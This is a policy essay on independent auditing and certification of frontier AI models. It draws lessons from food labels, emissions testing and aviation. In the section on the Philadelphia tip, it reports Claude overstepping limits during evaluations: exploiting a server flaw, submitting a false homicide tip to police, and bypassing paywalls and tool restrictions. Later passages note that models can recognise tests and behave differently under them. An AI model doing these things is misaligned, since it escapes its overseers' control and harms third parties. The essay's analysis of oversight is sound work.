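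The certifier does not test the model, and the standard does not set a maximum level of risk. Suppose a company requires a senior manager to approve any model that fails a safety test. If the auditor picks five models that failed and finds a signature for each, the company has followed its process, even if the manager should have refused all five.

Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if one releases a model that the other would have held back. A company may also release several models during the three years, and the certificate does not cover any of them. The international rules for certifiers of management systems reflect this limit by barring companies from using the certification mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product itself has passed.

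Information security certificates, usually issued under a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001, have the same limit. They show that a company manages security in an organized way, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on the maker's own assessment for most of the systems it calls high-risk. It requires an outside body mainly where EU product law already did, or where no official standard exists for the maker to follow.

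| Type of AI | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems for hiring, education, credit scoring or policing | The maker |
| Systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features | The maker, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise usually an outside body |
| AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices or lifts | An outside body, if the rules for that product require one |
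| The most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision |

National governments appoint the outside assessors, which are called notified bodies. A maker that assesses its own system must still keep technical documents that regulators can inspect, as refrigerator makers do for the EU energy label. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

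The last row covers models like Claude and ChatGPT. Their developers must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require a certificate before release, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes a little further. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models. They don't have to if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter a lot while there are few evaluators to hire.

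### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment that explains how much they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

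Under California's SB 53, a frontier AI developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by policy researchers, explains that AI changes so fast that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. California therefore lets companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and gives government bodies the power to verify. This is self-declaration backed by law, and it works only if somebody can detect a false statement. According to the report, California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.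 A $1 million fine would also be small for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, at 0.2% of that revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a similar approach.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

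Incidents too minor for these laws still become public mainly because developers report them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies.

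Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had informed the White House and each agency involved. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are sensible reasons, but without the names readers could not check the company's judgment of the harm.

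Philadelphia's police department said that Claude had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to its website. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives, according to the Associated Press's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

The police objected that nobody had told them about the tip for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). The tip dated from July (The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, 2026), and Anthropic notified the department on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Even if Claude sent it on July 31, the delay was 68 days.

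Anthropic could be right about the impact, and the police could be right about the delay. Nobody was hurt, and no detective wasted time on the tip. But a false tip that got past the filter could have sent detectives after the wrong person for two months before Anthropic warned them.

California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped, because the law defines critical safety incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a tip in a spam folder is far less serious. The police would probably never have learned that an AI system sent the tip if Anthropic had not disclosed it. Self-reporting did bring out the truth, but Anthropic decided when to report.

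### Two proposals for independent checks

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the more detailed of two proposals researchers made in 2026. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify developers' safety claims and compare the developers' practices with written standards. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as training records. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

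The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second, soon, for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so a frontier audit in 2026 can't rule out deliberate deception by the company.

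The paper also proposes ways to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer, and standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favorable auditor. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors, using standards that the government approves. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but it does not choose one.

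Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and one works for UL Solutions, a successor of Underwriters Laboratories. These organizations could gain work from the proposal, which is a reason to read its optimism about auditing with some care, though few people outside them and the developers know how such tests work. The proposal also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking, and that if only some developers take part, the careful ones will bear costs that their rivals avoid.

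Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI, because buyers can't tell which companies spend heavily on safety. Publishing more doesn't solve this, because a company that documents its model's faults gives competitors and people who want to sue something to use against it, while a company that keeps quiet avoids that risk. They cite a small 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good, and investors who can't tell which companies are careful can't reward them for it.

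The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, wants certifiers to look at results in use as well as tests and paperwork. In high-stakes settings, a developer would need evidence that its system both does good and avoids harm. Evidence of good results would be easier to collect for an AI tool that reads X-rays, where a hospital can count missed tumors, than for a chatbot that people use for thousands of purposes. A certificate for good results in one setting also wouldn't show that the underlying model is hard to misuse, and misuse is the main worry about frontier systems.

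### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require outside evaluation, but many safety advocates thought it would do more harm than good.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the bill's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

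To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's bill, however, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest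 possible price point."

Bullock's objection is strong because, as with upfront fees for credit ratings, a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator next time, and an evaluator without a license would have little to lose from being lenient. Hashim mentions no rule in the draft that would stop developers from choosing their own evaluator.

The second dispute is over how hard it should be to stop a model. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that it didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it could leave courts with less power than they have now.

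One argument for a high bar is that a government that can easily ban a model could use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim, although critical of the draft, notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. A court hearing guards against that, but the same concern is no reason to go without standards for evaluators, since those would bind every developer equally.

Hashim credits the draft for its rules on company security and on models that escape control. He finds its approach to overriding state laws mostly similar to the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

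### Amodei's plan for outside testing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for much more the following month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and controls on the pace of the most advanced development. Under this law, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

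Amodei's "embedded evaluators" would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's. In today's tests, outsiders see only what the developer sends them. An embedded evaluator could have looked for Anthropic's missing transcripts without waiting for the company to assemble a file. Anthropic committed to the idea earlier in the fall and has begun working with such evaluators. But until a law requires them, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and other developers can decline to start one.

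The proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Compulsory audits would probably weigh more heavily on small developers than on Anthropic, which already pays for much of this work. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want them, but the audits could still be a good idea, because a developer that had to admit evaluators by law could no longer choose what they see.

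## What the certification record implies for AI safety claims

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls by legislators, company leaders and advocates for outside checks on AI. In the older trades, such checks worked only where the trade had certain features. AI has only some of those features, which limits what an AI certificate could honestly promise.

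### A standard to audit against

An ENERGY STAR laboratory needs a test method and a limit. Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators don't agree on what counts as a dangerous capability or an acceptable risk, and that many AI companies' claims are too vague to verify. A claim that a company takes misuse seriously can hardly be shown to be false, unlike a claim that a refrigerator uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year.

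Early in 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, asked experts in fields such as aerospace, cybersecurity and medical devices what makes certification work. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and test techniques. At the time, the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval, and CDEI doubted that voluntary AI certificates were ready to communicate trust. The standard has since been published, but it covers how a company manages AI rather than the models themselves.

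Organic farming is a partial counterexample. California's organic farmers began inspections with a short, vague standard and worked out the details later. AI companies are about to do things in a similar order. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), six leading companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 but set January dates for their control standards. The auditors may have to start by checking each company against its own policies.

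A shared standard could follow. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release.

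### A product that stays the same

A dishwasher that passes its test in January is the same machine in June. Food recipes do change, so kosher agencies list the approved ingredients in the contract, and a factory needs permission to add a new one.

AI developers change their systems much more often, and outsiders may not notice. Brundage and colleagues describe companies switching to weaker versions of a model when their servers were overloaded, without telling the people evaluating it. They want certificates that lapse when something important changes. Similarly, an aviation company must have its approval amended if it no longer meets the original terms. But nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new review.

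CDEI had noticed that more detailed cybersecurity certificates tend to go out of date sooner. A certificate for how an AI company decides on releases might stay accurate for a year but reveal little about any one model. A certificate for a model's behavior would be more useful but might stay accurate for only weeks.

### The cars that recognized their test

Certifiers usually assume that a product behaves the same way in the laboratory as it does for the customer, but Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars behaved differently in the two settings. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every car sold in the United States needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA, and these cars had theirs from model year 2009.

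Volkswagen had found that it could not build a diesel that met a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and that enough Americans would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, its engineers instead wrote software that recognized the published sequence of speeds that emissions laboratories use when they test a car on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 the engineers refined the software to also use the steering wheel's angle to recognize a test.

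Two later checks missed the fraud. Manufacturers retested their own cars after production, and the EPA retested a few dozen vehicles a year (Yacobucci 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because only a non-standard test could expose the software. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with defeat devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973.

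Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by measuring exhaust while driving on real roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group that wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean outside the laboratory. Some Volkswagen models exceeded emissions limits by 5 to 35 times. After the study came out in 2014, Volkswagen gave regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations for more than 18 months before admitting the truth in September 2015.

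Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties on top of $15.7 billion in earlier settlements. The total came to about $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars involved. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment that had been used to expose its cheating.

AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) also reports that some AI models can recognize a test, so they could pass one in the same way.

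### Rivals and other outsiders

The West Virginia researchers could check Volkswagen's claim because anyone can get hold of a car and drive it. In the food trades, a competitor exposed Randy Constant's organic fraud and a private investigator exposed Doheny, the Los Angeles kosher shop.

OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems, but AI rivals face the same limits on access as other outside testers.

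Brundage and colleagues suggest compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power and resembles the quantity audit of an organic farm. In an invented example, a developer's chips could do 100 units of work in three months, and its records show 40 units for training known models, 45 for serving customers and 5 for idle time. An auditor would ask about the other 10, which could have gone into an undisclosed model.

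This method would have the same weakness as its organic counterpart, because a small secret project could go undetected within the margin of error. It also needs honest records. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take most claims about computing power on trust at the levels of auditing that are practical now.

### Too few clients

By 1970 the Orthodox Union certified food for 475 companies. If they had all paid the same, each would have supplied about 0.2% of the Union's certification fees. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of their fees, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could keep every client below that share.

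Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September. A certifier that worked for all six and had no other business would get about 17% of its income from each. If three such certifiers split the six companies equally, each would have two clients and get half its income from each. Competition among certifiers, which is supposed to protect buyers, would therefore make each certifier more dependent on each client.

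An auditor with other lines of work would depend less on AI developers. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) predicts that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms, which have many clients. But accounting firms have been compromised by selling other services to the companies they audit. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. American organic law forbids certifiers from selling advice separately, and an AI scheme could copy that rule.

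Certifiers' beliefs have become an issue too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that regards advanced AI as a grave risk. Lytton counted a shared sense of religious duty among the strengths of kosher certification, and a shared worry about AI might similarly make evaluators careful. But kosher consumers largely share their certifiers' convictions, while AI evaluators also have to persuade people who think the danger is exaggerated.

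Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's company certified Anthropic's management system and sells accredited AI audits, so it stands to gain if customers insist on accreditation. Accreditation alone would not settle the question, since Constant kept his organic certificate for years while the Department of Agriculture supervised his certifier.

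### Certifiers who rely on one another

Kosher agencies have a reason to watch each other because they rely on ingredients that other agencies have certified. Many AI products also depend on other companies' work. A company that sells software to hospitals, for example, may build it on another company's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. Whoever certifies the hospital software would then have a reason to object to a careless certificate for the model.

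Objecting might achieve less in AI than it does in the kosher trade. An agency that distrusts a vanilla certificate can tell its client to buy vanilla elsewhere. But a software company may have only a few leading models to choose from, and switching could mean rebuilding and retesting its product. A mistake about a popular AI model would also spread further than the kosher vinegar error of 1986, because it would affect everything built on that model.

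### Penalties and buyers

The enormous penalty Volkswagen faced did not deter it from cheating, probably because it thought it was unlikely to be caught. California's fines for false statements about AI risk are far smaller.

Losing a certificate could cost a developer more than a fine, but only if customers insist on certified models. Taking a popular AI model off the market would also be harder than closing a butcher's shop, because its users may depend on it. Regulators might therefore hesitate, and since developers would know this, a more believable threat would be to stop the company from signing up new customers, much as Fairtrade's certifier limits a suspended trader's new contracts.

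In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, compared possible AI certificates with ENERGY STAR and with LEED, a rating for green buildings. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) suggests that certificates could help buyers find trustworthy systems, but notes that new schemes struggle to gain credibility.

The comparison works best for faults that hurt the buyer. ENERGY STAR appeals to buyers' self-interest, and NTIA cites savings of about $450 a year for a typical household. A business that buys a chatbot saves nothing when the chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, so it has as little reason to want a strict check as Chile's drivers did. Buyers might support a certificate for accuracy or privacy, but probably not one for preventing catastrophes.

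Advisers to both governments saw limits to voluntary schemes. CDEI wrote in 2023 that some sustainability labels had failed because consumers did not recognize them, and that the least interested companies might need rules imposed on them. NTIA's *Learning From Other Models* recommends making some AI accountability measures compulsory, depending on the risk.

Large buyers could create some of the missing demand. Federal purchasing rules made the ENERGY STAR label valuable, and governments could likewise buy only certified AI. Insurers might also create demand. According to Brundage and colleagues, some now exclude harm caused by AI because they can't estimate the risk, and audits would give them better data.

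### One possible certificate

A certificate that accounted for these problems would be narrow. For example, it might cover only the claim that a particular model's safeguards stop it from helping people make biological weapons. The details below are invented, except for the audit costs.

The certificate would name the model version, its safeguards and the services through which customers use it. The standard would need a numerical limit, such as no more than one success in 100 attempts to get past the safeguards. If a certifier makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, it can be about 95% confident that the standard is met, because safeguards that failed on 1% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of withstanding all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

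That is still weak protection. At a 1% failure rate, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the certifier would need about 30,000 attempts that all failed. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that critical systems need far more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods can't provide it. The result would also apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

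Volkswagen's cars passed the emissions test partly because it was public and easy to recognize. The certifier would therefore keep its questions secret and send some of them through ordinary customer accounts that the developer couldn't identify. The developer would have to promise not to train the model on those questions.

The certificate would last six months at most. It would lapse sooner if the developer replaced the model, weakened a safeguard or connected the model to new tools. A yearly audit of the whole company would cover things that change more slowly, such as security and who approves a release, as well as models used only inside the company.

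Developers would pay a share of their revenue into a common pool. An oversight body would assign certifiers at random and have a second certifier repeat a fifth of the work, as in the Gujarat experiment. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. A developer with four major releases a year would need four limited audits and one deeper one, costing about $2.2 million to $3.4 million in total. At the upper figure, auditing six developers would cost about $20 million a year, and the repeat work would add about $4 million. A levy of 0.25% on a combined revenue of $10 billion would cover both.

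**What ends it.** The oversight body would decide, so certifiers would not have to punish the companies they work with.

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The developer makes a major change | The certificate lapses until a new test, with no blame attached |
| Someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards | Suspension until the developer fixes the fault and passes again |
| The developer hides an incident or refuses access | Withdrawal and a public notice |
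| The developer lies to the certifier | Withdrawal, a one-year ban and a report to the authorities |
| The repeat tests contradict the certifier | A new certifier retests the model, and the old one may lose its accreditation |

Government buyers would have to agree in advance to stop buying from any developer that lost its certificate through dishonesty. Otherwise, losing the certificate might do the developer very little harm.

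### Is it too early?

Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* adds that other fields took decades to build the institutions that make independent evaluation credible.

There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organizations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. The UK's AI assurance market employed around 12,500 people in 2024, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly*, so most of them must have been doing other work. If a law suddenly required more audits than the specialists could handle, they would probably do them badly.

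This is a good argument against a general certificate of AI safety, which no one could honestly issue yet. It is weaker against narrow certificates for things that auditors can already check. For example, an outsider could verify that a company's hacking tests are cut off from the internet. That would have been useful to Anthropic, whose models reached real systems because of a configuration error. Waiting for perfect standards can also slow progress, since organic inspectors improved their rules partly by using them.

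### The burden on small companies

An audit bill of $2.2 million to $3.4 million would be 0.4 to 0.7% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 44 to 68% for one that takes in $5 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some startups might give up on launching products, much as some small growers left California's organic program.

Basing fees on revenue would remove most of this difference. The full rules could also apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models, with lighter checks for companies that build on a certified model. Large companies could still write the standard to their own advantage. The organic law limited that risk by giving farmers and food handlers a minority of seats on its standards board, and an AI board could cap the developers' share in the same way.

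### False comfort

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that badly designed assessments could miss the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Aviation shows that a certificate can attract trust it doesn't deserve. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. In internal surveys, 39% reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

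Careful wording on an AI certificate would help, but many buyers will not read it, just as many kosher consumers think the symbol is a health claim. The certificate might do less harm as an entry in a public register that states its limits than as a seal on an app.

The danger would be greater if certification also protected companies from lawsuits, a possibility that NTIA raised in 2024. People harmed by a wrongly certified model might then be unable to sue, and developers would have another reason to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators should at least withhold this protection until repeat tests have shown that the certifiers are accurate.

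### Frauds a trade could survive

No one is known to have died from a false kosher, organic, fair trade or energy label. Buyers mostly lost money or, in Monsey, had to make their kitchens kosher again. These trades could take decades to improve their checks because their failures did limited damage.

Other industries learned from more harmful failures. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval of new medicines only after the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. In 2008, baby formula contaminated with the chemical melamine put thousands of Chinese babies in the hospital, and many consumers still distrusted Chinese milk a decade later. Even aviation, whose business leaders had asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s, tightened its standards sharply after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

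The worst outcomes that AI developers promise to prevent, such as an engineered epidemic, could be far deadlier than any of these. Anyone who expects AI certification to improve through scandals, as food labels did, is assuming that the early scandals will be small. Some have been, such as Claude's false murder tip. Engineers in other dangerous industries treat near-misses like that as warnings, but outsiders can learn from them only if the company reports them.

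Oversight bodies can also test certifiers without waiting for a real fraud. The Government Accountability Office did this to ENERGY STAR by submitting 20 products that didn't exist. An oversight body could give AI certifiers a model with a planted flaw, without telling them about the flaw, and count how many find it. Certifiers who pass might still miss flaws that nobody planted, but those who fail should not be certifying real models.
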